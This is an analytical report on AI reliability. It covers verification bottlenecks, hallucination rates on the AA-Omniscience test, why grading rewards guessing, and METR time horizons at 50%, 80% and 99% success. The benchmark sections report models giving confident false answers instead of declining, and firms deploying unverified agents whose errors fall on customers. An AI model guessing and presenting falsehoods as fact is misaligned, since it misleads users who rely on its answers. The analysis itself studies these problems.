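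Even if Marcus is right about the networks, engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of five 99.1%. Agents can also use calculators, databases and programs that test their code, so a network's mistake may only mean another attempt. Marcus could fairly call such an agent the hybrid he asked for, but a firm deciding whether to remove a reviewer only needs to know whether the combination works.

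This reply depends on the errors being independent and on a test being available. Copies of one model have the same gaps, so voting among them can't remove a mistake they all make. A program can test whether software runs, but not whether a legal strategy is wise. The rapid growth of time horizons since GPT-4 counts against any claim that neural networks are close to their limit. However, METR measures that growth on tasks that a program can score, which is where the reply works best.

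Marcus's claim is therefore a reason to expect that reliability will keep limiting the automation of work that lacks a good automatic test, for as long as the models' underlying design stays the same. It implies that in 2027–2029 larger models will still make errors on problems unlike their training data, and that most gains in reliability will come from the tools around them. If larger models became dependable on such problems without tools, his claim would be much weaker.

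### Checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are far more optimistic about what AI can do. They expect it to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months and to push the cost of measurable work towards zero, but they worry that people will not be able to verify the results.

Their model lines up all the tasks in the economy from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Task i has two costs:

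cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/S.

K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge, so automation gets cheaper as either grows. The cost of verifying a result depends on the expert's wage, w, the expert's experience, S, and the time it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, t. That time is a few milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture-capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known.

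Firms automate a task when the AI costs less than the wage, and they verify the output when verification costs less than their budget for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI works and people verify | Runaway Risk Zone: AI works unverified |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people work and can verify the results | Pure Tacit Zone: people work and cannot affordably verify the results |

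In the model, AI work adds to productive capacity only in the Safe Industrial Zone, where it is affordable to verify. Suppose that 40% of tasks are affordable to verify, spread evenly across difficulty levels. When AI can cheaply do 30% of tasks, verified AI work covers 12% of the economy's tasks and unverified work covers 18%. When AI can cheaply do 60%, verified work covers 24% and unverified work 36%. Once AI can cheaply do every task, verified work covers 40%, and adding computing power does not raise that share.

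The ceiling can also fall. In the model, people gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice and lose it at a constant rate. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody adds practice to replace it, experience eventually halves. Each check then costs twice as much, so fewer tasks are worth checking. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-workers that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline is consistent with their mechanism, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

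The result also depends on wages staying fixed. In an extension where experts' wages rise faster than their experience, a more experienced verifier costs more per check. Training more experts might still help by making them less scarce.

Several things can make more tasks affordable to verify. A firm can afford to verify a task when the feedback time t is less than B × S/w, so doubling the budget doubles the longest feedback time it can afford. Stricter legal liability would raise budgets by making firms bear more of the losses from errors. Simulated practice could replace lost experience, and tools that make an agent's actions easier to inspect would shorten t. Some results are also much easier to check than to produce. For example, mathematicians can verify a proof without understanding how an AI found it.

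Automated checking could raise the ceiling much further. Catalini and colleagues accept that more computing power makes such checking cheaper, but they argue that it creates false confidence because an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. If an agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and each checker independently catches 90% of the errors, two checkers leave only 0.1% of tasks wrong. But if 30% of the errors come from blind spots that every checker shares, about 3% of tasks stay wrong however many checkers the firm adds. Whether AI checking removes the ceiling therefore depends largely on how many errors different systems share.

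The paper does not settle that question. Its model includes a penalty for correlated errors, but Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty is large and leave the full formal treatment to a later version. They also don't fit the model to data, so it cannot show whether the ceiling is 40% or 90% of tasks.

Part of the ceiling comes from how the model defines human verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test for it, it counts as execution, so the verification that remains is human by definition. The important question is how quickly that remainder shrinks, and the paper describes tasks moving to AI as soon as people can measure them well. I think the argument therefore supports a moving limit better than a fixed one.

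Firms can still use AI despite the bottleneck. Those that bear only part of the loss from an error may profit from deploying agents that nobody verifies, while customers and the public bear the rest. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity rises sharply but much of the output does not do what people wanted. In that case, the bottleneck would lead to errors and waste more than to unused AI.

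For 2027–2029, their argument implies that unverified AI work will grow faster than verified work, that people able to vouch for results will earn more, and that firms will increasingly sell insured outcomes. The view that the brake is temporary instead implies that the cost of checking each task will fall as AI checkers improve. Falling spending on checks would fit either view, because firms also save money when they stop checking. Researchers would have to count the errors that surface later to tell the two views apart.

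## Whether AI models invent facts less often than they did

Errors are easiest to count when every question has one known answer, as in AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test run by Artificial Analysis. Even so, people can read its results in opposite ways. Claude Opus 4.1 had a hallucination rate of 48% in November 2025, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 73% on the same version of the test in September 2026. But the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 31% with Opus 4.1 to 24% with Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to those instead of declining. Fable 5.1 knows far more, so it fails on fewer questions, but it seldom declines the ones it can't answer.

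### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. An AI agent wrote the 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong.

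The models work without web search or documents, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model then grades the answers. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and a partial answer or an abstention counts as zero, so the net score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

The developers tried each question on models from several companies and kept a set that was hard for those models. A model that gets 30% of these questions wrong will therefore do much better on everyday questions. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a user will get a false answer.

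Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025: Opus 4.1 with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36.

Scores then rose quickly. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 33. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 on a later copy of the page. On 1 November, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54.

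The 54 comes from a new version, v1.1, so subtracting 44 from it doesn't measure progress. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions and uses a different AI model as the grader. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some faulty ones and added new ones.

Most models score lower on v1.1, so 54 probably understates the improvement. But Fable 5.1's score rose, from 43 on the old version to 46 on the new one. Its accuracy barely changed, from 67% to 68%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the published questions.

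### Turning the rate into a count of wrong answers

The hallucination rate covers only the responses that were not correct, so multiplying it by their share gives the share of all answers that are wrong:

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.43 × 0.86). Its net score of 20 on the leaderboard, which is 57 minus 37, confirms this.

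GPT-5.5 gave about 0.65 false answers for every correct one, a ratio of 37 to 57. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* claims that it gave 1.51 confident false answers for every correct one. That figure matches 86 divided by 57, which suggests a misreading of the 86%.

The table converts published results into answers per 100 questions. Where Artificial Analysis gives only two of the three figures (accuracy, net score and hallucination rate), the third is calculated using the formulas above. The last column leaves out partial answers and abstentions. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

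| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Share of definite answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 70% |
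| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate at launch but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because it could answer so few questions correctly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out in the same month and differ mainly in how often they answer when uncertain. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 11 more right than Opus 4.7 and 17 more wrong.

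A very low rate can also mean that a model rarely attempts an answer. In September the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it would have got wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on v1.1 is more impressive, but Argon also abstained often. It did not have one of the three highest net scores, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy must be below 50%. Between 2% and 4% of all its responses were wrong answers.

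### More knowledge or more abstention

Both have improved, and different companies have relied on them to different degrees.

Google's gains in early 2026 came almost entirely from its newer model declining to answer more often. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. Wrong answers fell from about 39 per 100 questions to 22.

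OpenAI's hallucination rates have changed less regularly. Artificial Analysis attributes GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 mostly to knowledge. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's leading models rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The share of wrong answers therefore fell by at least 45% in one release, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

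Anthropic's leading model, by contrast, now has much more knowledge but also guesses more often when it lacks the answer. The highest accuracy on the original test rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in September 2026, when Fable 5.1 held the record. If Fable 5.1 had guessed only as often as Opus 4.1 when it lacked the answer, it would have got 16% of the questions wrong instead of 24%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, the November 2026 leader, gets fewer questions wrong than Opus 4.1, the November 2025 leader, mostly because it abstains more often when it doesn't know the answer. A model with Carbon's knowledge and Opus 4.1's hallucination rate would get about 20% of the questions wrong, while one with Opus 4.1's knowledge and Carbon's hallucination rate would get about 7% wrong. Carbon itself gets 5% wrong. This comparison probably understates how much knowledge contributed, because it spans two versions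 of the test and v1.1 is harder for most models.

The sudden drops suggest that a model's willingness to abstain depends heavily on how the company trains it, and doesn't follow automatically from general ability. When the test launched, Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B outscored newer models that did better on most other tests, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. A company can therefore lower the rate quickly, but the rate can also rise again in its next model.

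An average can also hide differences between fields. At launch, Opus 4.1 was the most reliable model on law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science. A hospital or a law firm would need results for its own field.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) explains guessing through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The paper compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones.

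Suppose that someone gives the model a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. A model that never wrote falsehoods would assign them almost no probability, so it would sort the pile perfectly. It follows that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods. The theorem gives a lower bound:

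share of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − v − δ.

Here v is the ratio of true answers to plausible false ones, which is tiny when a question has many possible wrong answers. The other correction, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If both corrections are negligible and the model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly, at least 20% of what it writes will be false.

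Telling true statements from false ones is especially hard for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. The number of facts that appear only once is a good guide to how many never appear, an idea they trace to Alan Turing.

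The second stage of training, which turns this model into a useful assistant, could teach it to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and abstaining has none, so always guessing gives a higher expected score. Almost all of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

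OpenAI published an example with the paper, using SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that grading caused the guessing.

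Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to announce the rule in the question. If a test should reward answers only above a confidence level t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is q then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. That is positive only when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of one point, 75% needs three, and 90% needs nine. AA-Omniscience, with its one-point penalty, rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

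Some scoring rules that look strict still reward guessing. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that Haas and colleagues at Google published in 2025. Its main score, F, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. An extra guess raises F on average if its chance of being right is above F/2. The best model in the original paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F of about 56%, so it would have gained from any guess that was more than 28% likely to be right.

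Incentives outside specialist tests have started to change. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which companies often quote when they release a model, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate, a guess raises the index only if it is at least 59% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, built with the legal AI company Harvey, that gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

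### What the theorem does not show

The theorem applies to models that closely match the frequencies in their training text, so it doesn't prove that hallucination is unavoidable, though people sometimes cite this paper as proof that it is. An assistant that answers "I don't know" far more often than its training text does has a large δ, and the lower bound then no longer implies that it will make errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

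The program would also be nearly useless, so the practical question is how much a model has to give up to avoid errors, which the theorem doesn't answer. A penalty helps only if the model can tell a well-founded answer from a guess, and whether agents can predict their own failures is a separate empirical question. The theorem also doesn't show how much of the guessing in current products comes from the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra show that companies could cut guessing sharply without losing accuracy, even while most tests still rewarded guessing.

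### Tests with other denominators

The best-known sign that hallucination was getting worse came in April 2025, when OpenAI published the system card, or safety report, for its o3 model. On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about public figures, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 was also more accurate, at 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more right ones and more wrong ones.

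If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 declined about 37% of them and o3 only 8%. About 75% of the answers o1 gave were right, compared with 64% of o3's. The smaller o4-mini did worse than either, with 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate, so greater knowledge does not explain the whole rise in hallucination.

A model can become more accurate and still hallucinate often. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a large gain in knowledge, but Gemini 3 Pro also had an 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Its successor abstained more often.

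Summarising tests a different skill, because the model is given the facts. Vectara, a company that sells search tools, asks models to summarise articles using only what the articles contain. A checking model then looks for statements that the article does not support, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain any. On the older set of articles, the best models had rates below 1%. In late 2025 Vectara switched to a larger set with longer articles, on which the best rate was about 3% and several leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were above 10%. The rates rose because the test changed, not because the models got worse, but the older figures had made the problem look almost solved.

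Longer conversations are harder still. *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding, and continues each over several turns. The models must cite a source for factual claims, and an automated checker finds the source and tests whether it supports the claim. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time. Companies have since released several generations of models, so this figure is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The result does show that web access doesn't remove the problem, because a model can find a real document and misreport what is in it.

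Developers' own figures reflect everyday use more closely but are harder to check. For the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI took a sample resembling real ChatGPT conversations, allowed web browsing, and had another model check the factual claims. The reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% smaller share of false claims than o3 and produced 78% fewer responses with a major factual error.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and that whole responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. The comparison used conversations in which users had reported mistakes. The improvement is smaller for whole responses because removing one false claim from a long answer can leave another, so a user who must check an entire report gains less than the 33% figure suggests. Both figures compare one OpenAI model with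 another, so neither shows how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

Together these tests make it likely that the best models of late 2026 invent facts less often than those of 2024 and 2025 when answering the same questions. The evidence is strongest for short factual questions and weaker for long documents and conversations, where test sets change often and few organisations have published results for the newest models.

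### What knowledge and abstention are worth

If t is the earlier break-even threshold for answering, 1 − H/L, the penalty t/(1 − t) equals L/H − 1, where H is the cost of having a person do the job and L is the loss from an undetected error. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience therefore suits a user for whom an undetected error costs twice as much as having a person do the job.

Many errors cost far more than that. The next table shows the November 2026 scores recalculated with larger penalties and without the small cost of running the AI. A score of zero means the user would do equally well with a model that declined every question.

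| Loss from an undetected error | Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the human cost | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 times | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 times | 9 | −130 | about 18 |
| 100 times | 99 | about −2,110 | about −390 |

Fable 5.1 is worth more than Carbon only when an undetected error costs less than about one and a half times as much as having a person do the work. That might be true of brainstorming, or of work that someone will check anyway. When an error costs ten times as much as the work, Fable 5.1 does harm if no one checks its answers, while Carbon is still useful. When an error costs a hundred times as much, neither should answer these questions unsupervised.

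Both models might do better if the user stated the penalty, since they could then decline more often. Ordinary questions are also easier than those on the test. But the test shows that abstention still falls well short of what high-stakes work needs. Carbon's definite answers are right 93% of the time, short of 99% reliability, even though its instructions told it to answer only if confident.

According to the table, a user saves L − H when a model declines a question it would have got wrong, and H when it learns the answer to a question it would have declined. If L is ten times H, avoiding an error is worth nine times as much as gaining a right answer, so a company selling to hospitals or banks should prioritize abstention.

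That advantage shrinks as errors become rare. Carbon gets about 5 questions in 100 wrong and leaves 37 without a full answer. If it declined those 5 as well, it would make no errors, but people would still have to deal with about 41 questions in 100. Further labour savings would require a model with more knowledge or a less labour-intensive way to handle the questions it declines.

AA-Omniscience does not allow web search, but a product could send the model's doubtful questions to a search tool before involving a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models which know little but rarely guess may suit this arrangement, because they can recognise when they need to look something up. They also point out that searching requires some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that sees the abbreviation MCP in a software question and searches for "Multi Client Persistence"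 instead of "Model Context Protocol". Saying "I don't know" at the start would have been safer.

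## Whether success at 80% or 99% follows success at 50%

An agent that does a long job alone has to get many steps right. Tests of single factual questions measure little of that ability, and METR's time horizons measure it better. The claim that reliability will limit automation only temporarily rests mostly on METR's expectation that horizons at high success rates will grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR has measured horizons at 50% and 80%, but nobody has measured one at 99%, so any 99% figure is an extrapolation.

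### How fast the 50% horizon has grown

The estimated doubling time of the task horizon depends on the starting year. In January 2026 METR estimated 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest.

Part of the acceleration came from METR's test, because METR had just replaced its set of 170 tasks with a larger one. On the new set, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. METR had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

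The tasks in the larger set soon became too short for the newest models as well. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones, and the exponential trend continued, although models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

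Those last two figures are third-hand, but they fit METR's earlier ones. METR's January estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 214 minutes. If the work-week figure means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 3.5 times in the 13 months between GPT-5's release and Astra's, or about once every 3.7 months.

That is faster than the long-run trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her forecast of 24 hours allowed for faster growth, and Astra seems to have passed it months early.

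### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Growth in task horizons at 50% success matters less to an employer than growth at success rates high enough for unchecked work to be profitable. The table lists METR's 50% and 80% horizons for six leading models. The last column shows how often each model would fail a task that takes a person 15 minutes, calculated with METR's formula.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied failure rate on a 15-minute task |
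|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 | 16% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 | 1.5% or more |

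METR measured the first four models on its old tasks and the last two on the larger set. tdo (2025) collected the 80% figures for o3, Opus 4 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Naam read the 80% figure for Mythos Preview off METR's chart.

Up to Opus 4.6, the table supports the sceptics. In the ten months after o3, the 50% horizon doubled about three times and the 80% horizon less than twice. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, but the implied failure rate on 15-minute tasks barely changed.

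The table can't show whether Mythos Preview narrowed the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Its 80% horizon was more than three times that of Opus 4.6, which suggests that it did, but its 50% horizon of 16 hours is only a lower bound. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes 16 hours as the upper edge of METR's range, where measurements are noisy. If the true figure were 40 hours, the ratio between the two horizons would be 10 again, and the implied failure rate on 15-minute tasks would be about 4.5%. That would still be half the rate for Opus 4.6, so reliability on short tasks improved either way.

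Over a longer period the two horizons have grown at similar rates. According to Naam, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours in early 2026. That is about 12 doublings in six years, or one every six months, which is close to METR's doubling time of 196 days for the 50% horizon. The drift of 2025 could therefore be a temporary departure from parallel growth or a result of how METR fits its curves.

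### How much of the gap comes from the method

METR fits one S-shaped curve to each model's results on tasks ranging from a few seconds to 20 hours long. If a strong model fails a very easy task, the whole curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. A few careless mistakes can therefore make the gap between the two horizons look much wider.

In its March analysis, METR tested how much results on short tasks affect the horizons estimated for Opus 4.6. It replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

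Until March 2026, a penalty in METR's code also widened the gap by making every curve too flat. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The Opus 4.5 figures in the table date from before the correction, so the true ratio for that model was probably below 10.7.

The other problem is error in the task lengths. METR's estimates of how long tasks would take people were usually within a factor of four of the times it later measured. The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. The same noise lowers the 80% horizon. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, watching how the results changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and the corrected 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes, which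 reduces the ratio between them from 10 to 6. METR stresses that this correction is very uncertain.

The choice of tasks also affects both horizons substantially. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, which could in principle have entered training data, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Excluding these tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did unusually well on a few public tasks in machine-learning research. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

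The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is steadier than either horizon. Excluding the public tasks also lowers Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, to about 51 minutes, so the ratio drops only from about 10 to about 8.

METR's most useful test of parallel growth used a simpler model in which every AI has the same β. METR hid one family of similar tasks, fitted the model to the rest, predicted the hidden results, and repeated this for every family. The common β predicted better than any other curve it tried, including the standard one with a separate β for each AI. With a common β, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow in parallel.

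This result favours METR's expectation because it suggests that most of the differences in steepness between AI models are noise. But a simple statistical model can also do better in such a comparison because the data are too thin to estimate a more complicated one. With about 230 tasks, a slowly falling β would be hard to detect. The result makes it reasonable to assume parallel growth between 50% and 80%, but provides little evidence about 99%.

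### How long 99% would take to arrive

The simplest way to extend the curve is to assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this in 2025. Success then falls like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life completes half of its two-hour tasks, a quarter of its four-hour tasks and an eighth of its six-hour tasks. For a task of length t,

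p = (1/2)^(t/h).

Solving for t gives

horizon at rate p = h × log(1/p) / log 2.

If an agent fails at a constant rate over the length of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, h, and its 99% horizon is h/69. METR's S-shaped curve gives different fractions, which depend on its slope, β. With the common β, the 99% horizon is about h/240.

The table converts these fractions into delays. On Ord's assumption, if the horizon doubles every four months, agents will take about 24 months (4 × log₂(69)) to reach 99% success on tasks of the length they now complete 50% of the time.

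| Curve | Delay to 80% | Delay to 99% | Delay to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure per minute | 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| METR's curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons | 8 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| METR's curve with one β for all models | 10 months | 32 months | 48 months |
| METR's curve through Opus 4.6's two horizons | 13 months | 45 months | 67 months |

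These delays are illustrations, and the Mythos Preview row is the least certain because it uses a lower bound of 16 hours as the exact value. If the true horizon were 40 hours, that row would be close to the one for Opus 4.6. If the 80% figure were 3 hours instead of 4, the delay to 99% would rise from 27 months to 32. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, every delay in the table would be a tenth shorter.

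The common β is probably the best basis for an estimate, since it predicted unseen results best and doesn't depend on one model's scores. It gives a shorter wait than the 44 months calculated earlier for the optimists' case, which assumed the same pace but used a β of 0.6 from Opus 4.5.

Under the common β, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Naam's figures allow a rough check on the 80% horizon. He cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His comparison of the resulting estimates with OpenAI's internal work implies an 80% horizon of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models in October. However, the rule also extends METR's older results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be.

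Then, if the trend continued, models would reach 99% success on METR-style week-long tasks in the first half of 2029. Until then, a firm that needs 99% and cannot check the work could hand over only short tasks. A firm that needs only 80% because it checks everything could already hand over a day's work, if checking it is cheap enough.

### Tasks that an agent always fails

Ord's model gives the shortest delays but fits recent AI models poorly. It predicts a 50% horizon about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In the table of paired horizons, the ratio is more than 4 for every AI model with two measured values, and about 10 for the two newest of them.

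Among tasks near GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of every task, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. METR typically runs each task six to eight times, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would pass six attempts out of six on only about one task in 64.

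The constant risk can therefore describe an average over many tasks, but not a particular one. Some tasks are much riskier for an agent than others that take people equally long. METR also fitted a more flexible curve, in which the risk of failure per minute can rise or fall with task length, and for Opus 4.6 the fitted risk falls. Differences between tasks would produce this pattern, since the long tasks that an agent completes tend to be those with a low risk in every minute.

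Dividing a long task into short ones gives a misleading estimate of an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a 99% horizon of 10 minutes. A 40-hour task contains 240 stretches of 10 minutes. If each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the agent would finish only about 9% of such tasks, rather than half. The actual rate is higher because either the agent corrects many of its own mistakes along the way, or its failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

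Retries help less when failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, seven attempts and a perfect check would bring success above 99%. With GPT-5's pattern of failures and a mix of tasks averaging 50% success, one retry raises success to 58%, and unlimited retries raise it only to about 67%. The real limit would be a little higher, because an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten will often fail six times in a row and look as if it always fails. Even so, most of the rise from 50% to 99% has to come from models learning to do tasks that they now always fail.

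An agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length can't reach 99% if it has no chance at one task in 50. This is a version of Karpathy's problem of rare cases. A general improvement in a model can raise success on many typical tasks at once, which drives progress at 50%. Progress at 99% depends on the few strangest tasks of each length, where success may not improve at the same rate.

GPT-5 seemed to do a third of its two-hour tasks dependably. If firms can pick out such tasks in advance, they can automate them without the delay, and the 99% horizon understates how much work is ready for automation. However, passing every attempt is weak evidence of dependability, because an agent that fails one time in ten still has a 53% chance of passing six attempts in a row.

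### A possible ceiling just above 99%

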